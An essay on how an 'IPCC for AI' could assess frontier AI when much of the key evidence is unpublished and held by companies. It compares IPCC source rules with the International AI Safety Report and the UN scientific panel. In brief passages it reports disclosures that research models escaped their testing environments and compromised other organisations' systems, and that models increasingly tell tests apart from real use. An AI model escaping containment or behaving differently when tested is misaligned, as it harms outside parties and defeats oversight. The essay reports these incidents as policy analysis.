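# Company-held evidence and the proposal for an "IPCC for AI"

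## What the IPCC does and why it was proposed as a model for AI

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), created in 1988, is the United Nations body that assesses published research on climate change for governments. In its scientific assessments, experts judge what existing research shows and how certain it is, without doing new research. Since 2018, politicians, academics and technology executives have called for a similar panel on artificial intelligence, often calling it an "IPCC for AI". Two international assessments of AI now exist, the International AI Safety Report and the work of a UN scientific panel.

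A common objection to an "IPCC for AI" is that the IPCC summarises largely public research, while much of the knowledge about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, is company-held evidence. This means data, test results, models and know-how that a developer has but has not published. Frontier AI comes mostly from a few companies. How serious the objection is depends on what evidence an IPCC-style panel needs to see and who else it must then allow to see it. The IPCC has written rules on both points.

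### From published studies to an approved summary

In August 2021 the IPCC's member governments finalised a report containing the sentence "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land." The report, 1,300 pages long according to Nuclear Engineering International, came from the IPCC's Working Group I, which covers physical science. Two other working groups cover the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it, and a synthesis report combines the work of all three (Keating, 2026, *Why the standoff between nations over the next IPCC reports matters*).

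According to the IPCC's chronology, work on the 2021 report began in May 2017, when experts met in Addis Ababa to draft an outline. Governments approved the outline that September. Governments and observer organisations then nominated experts, and in January 2018 the elected officers of the working groups chose the teams. The IPCC counts 234 people from 64 countries. They are often described as "234 authors", but 36 of them were review editors, who check that the authors deal properly with reviewers' comments. The other 198, made up of 31 coordinating lead authors and 167 lead authors, wrote the report with help from many contributing authors.

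These teams read existing research for the IPCC and don't run climate models or take measurements for it. According to the Met Office's *The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6)*, more than 14,000 citations support the Working Group I report. Carbon Brief's *What 13,500 citations reveal about the IPCC's climate science report* notes that the report's team assessed more papers than it had room to cite.

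Outside experts review the first full draft. Anyone may apply, and the IPCC admits those with relevant expertise, according to its *Preparing Reports*. For Working Group I, this round took eight weeks in the spring of 2019. The authors then wrote a second draft and a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials read. Experts and governments reviewed the two together between March and June 2020. In all, the authors handled more than 75,000 comments, by the Met Office's count. They must consider every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments and the authors' replies when the report is complete.

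Authors also state how confident they are in each key finding, based on the strength of the evidence and the extent to which the literature agrees. They settle findings by discussion rather than by vote. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes the method as reasoned agreement, in which teams meet repeatedly to argue and, where they cannot agree, report the uncertainty in standard terms tied to likelihood scales. The IPCC's procedures (2013) also require lead authors to record scientifically valid views that do not fit the consensus.

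Governments are involved again at the end, when their delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line, with the authors present, until they agree on it. For the 2021 report, 195 governments did this online over two weeks. Governments "accept" the long chapters as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account without debating each line, and the lead authors remain responsible for their contents. The summary has to stay consistent with the chapters, so governments can bargain over its wording and emphasis but have no procedure for adding a finding that the chapters do not support.

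The 2021 report took a little over four years from outline to approval. A full cycle, with all three working group reports and the synthesis, usually takes five to seven. The current cycle began in July 2023 and its synthesis is due in 2029, but governments have not agreed on the timetable, despite six in-person meetings in a row. Some countries want all three working group reports out in time for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others argue that developing countries need longer to review the drafts. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that on 4 December 2026 governments agreed a budget for 2027 and put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. An AI panel that gave governments the same control over its outline, budget and schedule could face the same kind of delay, and a year matters much more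 in AI.

### Which sources the IPCC may use

The IPCC's rules give priority to peer-reviewed literature, meaning work that other specialists have checked before publication, but do not require it. The chapter *Peer Review* (2022), from a scholarly book on the IPCC, confirms that most of the literature in IPCC assessments has already passed review at a journal.

Under an annex to the IPCC's procedures, authors may use conference proceedings and reports from governments, industry, research institutions and international organisations. The IPCC (2024) explains in a factsheet on the literature it assesses that this is because some information about how people cut emissions or adapt to climate change appears only outside the journals. Authors who rely on such material must check its quality themselves, since no journal has done so. They may not cite blogs, social networks or broadcasts, and newspapers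 and magazines are not generally valid sources of scientific information. They also may not cite personal communications of scientific results, so a researcher cannot get an unpublished experiment into the report by telling an author what it found.

An IPCC author who wants to use information that is not publicly or commercially available must send the full reference and a copy to the working group's technical support unit, the staff who assist it. During the review period, the working group's co-chairs must give that copy to any reviewer who asks for it. The source goes into the reference list like any other. After publication, the IPCC's secretariat keeps the copy so that it can look into any later claim of an error in the report. A separate clause on drafting allows unpublished material only if experts and reviewers can obtain it and the authors can fully justify including it.

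In practice, the IPCC's test for a source is whether reviewers can inspect it. Publication is the usual way to meet this test, but a document that the public never sees can meet it too. Reviewers need to read a source to check whether the authors have understood it, and the stated purpose of the annex is to keep the use of literature "open and transparent". The IPCC revised these rules after the InterAcademy Council, a body representing national science academies, independently reviewed its procedures in 2010.

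If an AI panel adopted the same rules, it could admit a developer's published safety report as an industry report, and the panel's authors would judge how good the tests were. It could not admit an engineer's private account of a worrying result, even if the engineer was well placed to know. If a company had written up a test result but not published it, the panel could use it only if the company let a copy go to the panel's staff and to every reviewer who asked. Those reviewers would include government officials from many countries, volunteer outside experts, and perhaps people who worked for a competitor. IPCC reviewers receive draft reports in confidence, but the annex sets no confidentiality terms for copies of unpublished sources. It also has no category for material that authors may read but reviewers may not. A company would have an obvious reason to refuse if it had trade secrets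 to protect or test results that might help someone misuse a model.

The rules also include a deadline. For the Sixth Assessment Report, the cycle that includes the 2021 report, a journal had to accept a paper roughly one to three months before the final draft was complete. Papers accepted later had to wait for the next cycle.

### The proposals for an AI panel

The first official plan for an AI panel of this kind came from France and Canada. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community* (2019), President Emmanuel Macron proposed it in March 2018 when he launched France's AI strategy, and the two governments issued a joint statement in June and announced a mandate for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence at a G7 conference in December. Under the mandate, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, the panel would produce reports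 and assessments at its members' request and draw on experts from science, industry, civil society and government. The mandate lists "Data Collection and Access" first among the panel's possible themes, but does not cover how the panel would obtain information that a company preferred not to share.

Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the think tank The Future Society, made the case for the plan in the same month in *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He argued that AI resembled climate change in its complexity and uncertainty, and that a panel could give governments a solid base of facts and benchmarks for measuring progress. He wanted the panel to scrutinise "grey literature", meaning work outside the scientific journals, more closely than the IPCC does, because some writing on AI was fear-mongering with little rigour. He did not discuss good material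 that the panel could not reach.

In October 2023, shortly before the British government's first AI safety summit, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wrote the article with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They admired the IPCC for neither doing primary research nor proposing policy, which they thought spared it conflicts of interest, and they wanted the AI panel to work the same way. The panel's questions would include which models existed, what they could do, their technical specifications and where they might be in three years.

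Outsiders can answer some of those questions by using a product, but not the ones about specifications and unreleased models. Suleyman and Schmidt wrote that the panel would need "sufficient transparency" from companies, since companies did much of the most advanced work. They expected the panel to help bring about that transparency even before any law did, by giving companies "a trusted body to report into" and by creating expectations about what to share. If full access proved impossible, the panel would collect all the public information instead. That fallback is close to what the IPCC already does, and it would leave some of their own questions unanswered.

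A week later the same two men and five others, among them Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published design principles for the panel in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). The panel would regularly evaluate the state of AI, its risks and the likely timing of technical milestones, but it would have no regulatory power. The plan goes beyond the IPCC in one respect, because the panel would help produce measures of AI progress where agreed ones did not exist, though a network of government safety institutes would do the direct research.

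The proposal is brief but definite about company-held evidence. The panel should "respect and protect corporate intellectual property" so that all the major actors would feel comfortable sharing detailed information. Oddly, this appears under the heading "Impartial". It is also hard to reconcile with the IPCC's source rules, which make unpublished material available to any reviewer who asks. A panel that promised companies confidentiality would need another way for outsiders to check its conclusions, and the proposal does not include one. It also does not explain why a company would share anything damaging with a body that had no power to require it.

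Earlier in 2023, a group that included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI had described four possible international bodies in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). One was a Commission on Frontier AI, modelled on the IPCC and similar panels on biodiversity and the ozone layer. It would bring experts together to assess such matters as the dangerous uses of advanced systems, the effects of regulation on innovation and the distribution of benefits. The paper argued that an agreed account of where the technology was heading would be useful because experts disagreed widely about AI and some risks might call for international action before they materialised.

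One of the two main difficulties Ho and colleagues saw was a shortage of research. They contrasted the 14,000 papers behind the IPCC's 2021 report with what they called a relative lack of scientific work on the risks of advanced AI, and suggested that the commission run conferences and publish research agendas to encourage more. The volume of AI research is no longer the problem. Bommasani notes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, received over 25,000 submissions in 2025, while evidence on some basic matters, such as what people use the most general AI models for, remained minimal.

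The other difficulty was politicisation. Governments nominate experts for the IPCC, and if they did the same for an AI commission, it would have no discipline as robust as climate science to protect it from political interests. Ho and colleagues thought a commission worthwhile in most circumstances, but they doubted that one with broad political representation could build consensus effectively and wondered whether less formal advisory panels might keep up better with the technology.

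Neither difficulty is about access. The paper discusses companies' reluctance to open their models to outsiders, but in connection with two of the other bodies, one that would carry out safety research and one that would spread access to advanced AI. That division makes sense for a commission that reads papers and runs no experiments, but it leaves open why there was little published research. Scientists may not have done the work, or companies may have done it and kept the results to themselves.

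## What evidence AI companies hold, and how far climate science differs

The objection to an "IPCC for AI" is that a panel doing no research of its own can assess only what its authors and reviewers can read, and key evidence about frontier AI is unpublished. If the panel is limited to published work, its assessments will lack that evidence until companies release it, if they ever do.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that companies hold key evidence they haven't published. That evidence must be something that would change the panel's conclusions and that nobody outside the company can reproduce. If outsiders can establish an unpublished fact some other way, the panel is little harmed by the company withholding it.

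Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that scientific rigour calls for an emphasis on peer-reviewed research, "yet this rules out the most current proprietary ..." that leading AI companies hold. They doubted that any single body could be rigorous, current and globally inclusive at once. The paper followed a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024.

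A panel can accept reports that have not been peer reviewed, as the IPCC already does, but this does not give it access to test results that a company has never released.

### What outsiders can learn without the company

Outsiders know least about models that a company has built but not released. Companies sometimes mention that such models exist. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), a chart that Anthropic published in December 2026 includes its most capable internal system, which is not a product. But outsiders cannot put questions to such a system without the company's permission.

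Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but by then the company has already decided to release it. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI looked for a change of pace using four measures of capability. It reports an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, although a measure built from one coding test showed none. Companies' own results from before release remain largely inaccessible to outsiders, as do their experiments on containing models, according to Holz's article in the journal Science, *Who checks what AI can do?*

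Independent researchers can study training methods, but only on a small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the public recipes and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 arithmetic operations. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had used fewer than 10^26, far below outside estimates. A run of nearly 10^26 operations would be nearly ten million times the size of Patel and Han's largest, and the ratio they found between gains from data and gains from model design may not hold at that scale.

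Company accounts don't settle the matter either. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that total does not show how much went into any one model.

Outsiders have surveys and samples of AI usage. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled, and describes a tool, built on metadata from 8.3 million messages, for exploring ChatGPT use. These sources provide a good deal of evidence about how often people use AI, but a company can also see the conversations themselves, across all its users, including attempts at misuse that no one would admit to in a survey.

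Outsiders may not learn of an incident inside an AI company until the company reports it. Holz describes disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got out of their intended testing environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz writes that nobody outside those companies could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. That may be slightly too strong, since an organisation can find traces of a break-in on its own computers. But it could not tell from them what the model had been asked to do, or how many similar runs had ended harmlessly.

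Companies also know how much they use AI to build the next AI, which matters for any forecast of how fast AI will progress. Stewart mentions Epoch AI's data on OpenAI's fast-growing internal spending on AI coding, but spending is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has examined Anthropic and published a redacted report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a reader who guessed, without private information, which figures the full version contains.

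### How much companies disclose

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have scored the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The latest edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), checks 13 companies against 100 indicators of what a company makes public, on subjects including training data, risk mitigation and economic impact. Seven companies prepared their own reports. The researchers collected the information for the other six, using an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

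The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average fell partly because the researchers had made several indicators stricter and added four companies, all with low scores. Without those four, the average would have been close to 50. Some companies' scores still fell steeply, with Meta's dropping from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

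Stanford HAI lists four subjects on which the whole industry is opaque: training data, the computing used in training, how people use the models, and the effects on society. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three others earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. IBM's score of 95 is little help to a panel on frontier AI if the panel cannot learn these details about OpenAI's and Google's models. The index also measures only whether a company discloses something, so a company could score well and still leave out the test result that a panel most needed.

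### OpenAI's pretraining record

A disclosure in November 2026 shows unusually clearly what outsiders could and could not work out. It concerns pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Later stages turn the resulting base model into a usable assistant. They include reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

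Developers track pretraining with a number called loss, or log-perplexity. They give the model a text, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to each actual next token, and average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss means better prediction.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he conceded that publishing it gave "competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. He wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on loss.

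Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model assigned to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

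Nobody could have calculated this from OpenAI's products, because they run models that have been through the later stages of training, and because OpenAI took the test text from its own code. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that public information largely explains the jump. It was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving together. That is a reasonable explanation now that the curve has been published, but nobody could have used it beforehand to work out that the rate had risen sevenfold rather than twofold.

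Public measures of capability would not have given the figure either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indexes showed no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss, and that METR researchers took up this mismatch on 5 December. They hypothesized that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

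Outsiders cannot rerun the measurement without the base models and the private code, and they have to trust that OpenAI kept the code out of training. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. He reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Mowshowitz also raises a concern about the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed it with GPT-4o, so scores from before and after may not be comparable. That change came well before 2026, so it could distort the early part of the curve but would not by itself produce the recent break.

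The cause of the break is also hard to establish. OpenAI's chart has only dates on its horizontal axis. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on that axis, which would help to separate the effects of bigger training runs from those of better methods.

Even an accurate loss record would leave out much of AI progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's own loss curve and noted that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. His examples, as Faisal reports them, include three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which had almost the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3. The two companies' curves cannot show which company is ahead, because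 each measured loss on its own data and in its own units.

If loss became the basis for limits, companies would also have a reason to make it look worse than it was. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a deliberately silly example: a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, however capable it is. They think auditors would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler tricks, which a panel with only the published chart could not do.

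### Climate evidence was not all public

Fossil fuel companies kept evidence to themselves too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) traces this evidence to the 1960s. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, linked rising carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil researchers later made projections of global warming. In a 2023 study, Geoffrey Supran and colleagues compared these projections with the warming that followed and judged between 63% and 83% of them accurate. In public, ExxonMobil described climate projections as uncertain or speculative.

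The trade body did much the same. In 1980 it published a booklet that played down climate risks, six months after a Stanford engineer told its private task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

This history weakens the contrast between open climate science and closed AI research but does not remove it. ExxonMobil's findings agreed with those of independent academics, as Bommasani and colleagues also report, and university scientists could measure the same atmosphere and build their own models of it. The companies' conduct greatly damaged public understanding, but an assessment of the physical science could reach the right answer without their files.

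Tobacco is a closer parallel, since the companies made the product that scientists wanted to study. Their internal research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements stressing doubt. Outsiders still established the harm by studying smokers. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52% higher among smokers, and the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer ten years later. Scientists could do this work because cigarettes were on sale everywhere. Outsiders can study a released AI model in a similar way, though the company can change or withdraw it. They generally can't study an unreleased model this way, because only the company's staff have used it.

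### AI evidence is not all private

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the best counterexample to the claim that AI evidence is private. Researchers can examine such a model's internal workings, retrain it and remove its safeguards. They can also repeat one another's experiments on the same version, because no company can alter the copies they have. For general questions about how such systems work, a panel can draw on public literature much as the IPCC does.

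The reply is weaker when the question is about a particular closed model. A finding about an open model applies to a closed one only if the two are alike in the relevant respect, and outsiders often can't judge that because several leading companies don't disclose even the size or architecture of their models. Open models aren't fully transparent either. As Stanford HAI points out, a company can release weights without disclosing how much computing it used, how it assessed the risks or what people do with the model. The five open-weight developers in the Transparency Index outscored the eight closed ones on every group of indicators, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta all came in the bottom half.

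Outsiders can also follow companies' progress through their released products. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast in late 2025, as shown by a public capability index. OpenAI's models had gone through a similar change in 2024. Nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic's models sped up simply because large-scale reinforcement learning arrived later there than at OpenAI, rather than because AI was helping to build AI. Records of how Anthropic trained its models would help to answer this question.

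A panel would depend least on companies when studying social effects. Economists can study employment, and teachers can compare students' work, without seeing inside a model. The research that Stewart describes includes data on AI's growing role in mathematics papers and on whether better hacking abilities are affecting people's lives. Usage logs would improve such work by showing who used which system and for what, but researchers can observe the effects without them. An assessment that covered jobs, education and public opinion would therefore have much stronger evidence than one confined to the dangers of the newest models.

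### Speed and self-interest

Some of the difficulty comes from speed rather than secrecy, because a panel with a cycle of several years could have every document and still publish an outdated account. OpenAI's loss record became public on 22 November 2026. By 5 December, METR had analysed it, Anthropic had responded with its own curve, and METR had proposed an explanation for a puzzle in the data. None of this went through a journal. METR's first analysis appeared on its blog, and IPCC authors may not cite blogs. A panel would also have had to decide whether OpenAI's post was a blog or an industry report. Pouget and colleagues recommended at least yearly reports on advanced AI, partly to keep them from being outdated.

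The opposite also holds. A panel that reported every month would get no closer to an incident that a company had not disclosed.

Companies' self-interest is a separate problem that publication does not solve. Oil companies had a stake in what climate scientists found, but they did not create the system being studied or control the instruments that measured it. An AI company builds the model, often designs the tests, and chooses which results to release and when. Pouget and colleagues warn that conflicts of interest, legal worries and competition could affect what companies share. In the argument over loss, both companies were proposing rules for their own industry and supporting them with their own measurements. Faisal reports that Kaplan also called for outside auditors to work inside the companies and verify the figures for models that outsiders cannot access.

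## How the two international AI assessments get their evidence

The International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI both assess existing research, as the IPCC does. The latest report from each describes a process with no step for receiving test results confidentially. But companies do review drafts of the International AI Safety Report, and some members of the UN Panel come from the private sector.

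### The International AI Safety Report

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* began at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and 75 experts produced an interim edition within about six months. In a closing note, Bengio (2024) wrote that the team had excluded input from company representatives to avoid conflicts of interest.

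The writers could still use what companies had published, and they cited product documentation as well as research papers. Where a company had published nothing, they had to rely on outside estimates. One chart shows Epoch AI's estimates of the computation used to train notable models. These should be accurate within a factor of two for most models, but only within a factor of five for recent ones such as GPT-4, whose developer had not disclosed the figure.

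Bengio then invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next edition. He gave an email address and promised details later, but the invitation included no terms for material that a company wanted to keep confidential.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report in February. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to a briefing by the think tank BISI, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The writing team has over 30 members, most from universities and research organisations, and none lists a frontier developer as an employer. They drew on evidence "published before December 2025". They also worked with the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute on new scenarios and forecasts, which goes a little beyond assessing existing literature.

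Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior advisers, civil society groups, companies and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The 18 industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, but not xAI or any Chinese developer.

This review lets a company correct mistakes about its own products, but it doesn't give the writers new evidence they can cite. If a reviewer at OpenAI knew from an internal test that a paragraph was wrong, the reviewer could keep quiet, persuade the company to publish the test, or object without showing it. In the last case, the writers would have to decide how far to trust someone with an interest in the answer, and readers couldn't judge that decision. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, whereas Bengio and colleagues say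 only that the team considers feedback and incorporates it "where appropriate".

The edition helps readers see where its evidence comes from by marking with an asterisk any reference that a for-profit AI company published, or that has a majority of authors affiliated with one. A table near the start lists twelve language systems as examples, and eleven of them have asterisked references, usually the developer's own technical report. The asterisk signals a possible conflict of interest, not poor quality. It also misses some cases, such as a paper with a minority of company authors, or an independent study that relied on data a company had selected.

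Nine of the secretariat's fourteen members work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and may therefore hold unpublished results. If those results reached the writers, the report would draw on company-held evidence that its references did not show. The published account of the process mentions no such transfer. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report describes the secretariat's role as "operational support" in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. An official could still tell a writer informally that a claim looked wrong, and readers would have no way of knowing.

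### What the writers say about undisclosed information

Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. In Section 3.1 of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that much of this "remains undisclosed".

They accept that companies have legitimate reasons to keep training data private, including intellectual property and security, but note that secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Training data matters for safety because it shapes what a model can do. For example, researchers have shown that filtering it can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. Auditors who don't know what data a model was trained on will find it harder to judge what it may have learned.

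Outsiders can't get around this by building a similar model, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if that continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public. They also note that when a developer decides that a risk is acceptable, no established mechanism exists for checking that decision before release.

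They see some improvement. Several jurisdictions have begun to require safety disclosures and incident reports, though it is too early to know how useful the rules will be. Better open-weight models also give researchers more to study.

The section presents all this as a problem for policymakers and outside researchers, but it is equally a problem for the report's writers, who also work from what companies have published.

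### The evidence dilemma

Both assessments describe governments as facing an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes quickly and evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Bengio and colleagues explain that acting early may lead to ineffective or harmful rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. The UN Panel describes the same choice, citing their report.

Part of the delay comes from research that nobody has done yet, and part comes from evidence that a company has before anyone else sees it. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developers had these results before release, and everyone else depended on what they chose to announce. More money for independent research would help with the first kind of delay but do little about the second.

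Even full disclosure would not end the dilemma. Bengio and colleagues stress that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A panel that could read every internal test would know more than it does now, but it would still have to judge how well the results predict a model's behavior after release.

### The UN Panel

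The UN General Assembly created the Panel by consensus in August 2025, through resolution 79/325. The Panel must assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI by "synthesizing and analysing existing research". It must report every year and may also issue shorter thematic briefs. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, it can set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The FAQ mentions no power to demand information from a company.

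More than 2,600 people applied to join the Panel. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, with no more than two from any country, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three-year terms. According to the FAQ, they come from academia, the private sector, civil society and the technical community. The Panel's report lists their countries but not their employers, so it doesn't show which members work for AI companies.

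Panel members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, though the FAQ does not say whether the public can see these disclosures. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. These rules are meant to limit bias and don't give the Panel access to companies' unpublished evidence. A member who worked for a developer might know of an unpublished result but would presumably have to keep it confidential, and the Panel's mandate covers existing research, not members' private knowledge.

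The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out in July. The Panel first met in March 2026 and finished the report, its first, in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report's account of the process mentions no outside review and describes wider consultation with experts as a later step.

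The Panel's report has 386 references, including news stories from Reuters and The Guardian and blog posts by METR and Mozilla. The IPCC's source rules would mostly exclude such material. The looser standard lets the Panel use recent material, but its reference list doesn't use asterisks as the International AI Safety Report does, so Anthropic's safety policy appears unmarked among journal articles.

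The Panel is blunter than Bengio and colleagues about company information. It says that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the "testing data that developers choose to share". The law requires some disclosures, but without independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance "largely depends on developer goodwill". The Panel adds that outsiders could check certain tools for detecting dishonesty in closed models only if companies gave trusted evaluators deeper access.

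One of the Panel's responses is to call for structured dialogue between frontier developers, governments and scientists, which it describes as "critical". It considers existing venues, such as the AI summits and the companies' own Frontier Model Forum, partial and ad hoc, and suggests the UN as a possible host for a continuous dialogue. Dialogue might show the Panel what to ask for, but unless companies also agreed to hand over documents, it would learn only what they were willing to say in front of governments and perhaps their competitors.

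The next steps listed in the United Nations report are consultations with the scientific community, thematic briefs and attention to the outcomes of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states. The list does not include a channel for confidential evidence. The suggested briefs cover subjects such as the environment, child safety and financial markets, and none is about access to developers' test results. The United Nations (2026) said in its press release that the first comprehensive report would follow in 2027. No thematic brief appears to have come out by early December 2026.

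### How the two compare

Both bodies are much faster than the IPCC. Bengio's team published its first full edition in January 2025 and its second thirteen months later, with two shorter updates in between. *Second key update* (2025), released that November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. Even so, their figures go out of date quickly. The February 2026 edition put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more, while the UN Panel's figure for conversational AI five months later was over a billion. Neither report could include the training-loss records that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026.

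The independence of the two assessments can be questioned on different grounds. None of the International AI Safety Report's writers work for a frontier developer, but the British government commissioned the report and a British agency houses much of its secretariat. The UN Panel allows people from the private sector to be full members, though its named donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) include no AI company. Experts decide the content of both assessments. The International AI Safety Report's advisory panel gives only technical feedback, and the UN does not review or approve its Panel's findings.

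That freedom has a political drawback, because governments have not agreed to either text line by line, whereas they do so for an IPCC summary. The UN Panel has the stronger formal position. The General Assembly appointed it and met in June to hear a briefing on its work (United Nations, 2026). The International AI Safety Report depends on governments continuing to take part. An official from the US Department of Commerce sat on its advisory panel in 2024, but the United States is not among the countries that Bengio and colleagues name in 2026. According to the UN Panel, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. Two Americans sit on the UN Panel, but they do not represent their government.

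The International AI Safety Report has more contact with companies than the other assessment does, since five of the largest American developers read its draft. But this doesn't give it access to company-held evidence, and neither body can require a developer to show it anything.

The two bodies also share people. Bengio co-chairs the UN Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and at least four other members have worked on the International AI Safety Report as writers or advisers. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two assessments does not amount to two fully independent judgements.

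### Two findings traced to their sources

Section 3.2 of the 2026 edition describes threat modelling, in which a developer works out in advance how someone might misuse a model. Bengio and colleagues write that Meta uses such exercises and that Anthropic includes them in the safeguards it sets for releasing certain higher-risk models. The asterisks on both references mark them as industry sources. An outsider can confirm from these documents that the companies describe the practice, but would need internal records to check how thorough the exercises were or whether they changed any decision. In a table in the same section, Bengio and colleagues write more cautiously that developers "highlight their use of threat modelling".

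The UN Panel's finding about government experts is harder to check. The only source given for that paragraph of the UN report is the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited without a page number. The Safety Report's main paragraph on the subject, in section 3.1, makes the milder claim that policymakers "sometimes lack certain kinds of data" and cites no source. The UN Panel's stronger claim may well be right. People who test models for governments would know, but to confirm it they would have to describe what companies had shown them and what they had requested but not received.

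## Ways to give a scientific panel access to company-held evidence

People who test unreleased models usually work under confidentiality terms, so a panel can use what they know only if those terms allow it. Proposals differ on who should see the evidence first and how much should then reach the panel.

### Two reports and a trusted intermediary

Pouget and colleagues wanted to split the work between the UN and a separate body. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments as closely involved as they are in the IPCC. The separate body would report at least yearly on the risks of advanced AI. Independent academics would control the text of this second report, and they could deal with companies directly and decide which company information met a scientific standard. Pouget and colleagues considered the network of government AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International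 Science Council as possible hosts for the second report. They rated the Council the most independent of the three but doubted that it could deal with industry from as strong a position as a government body could.

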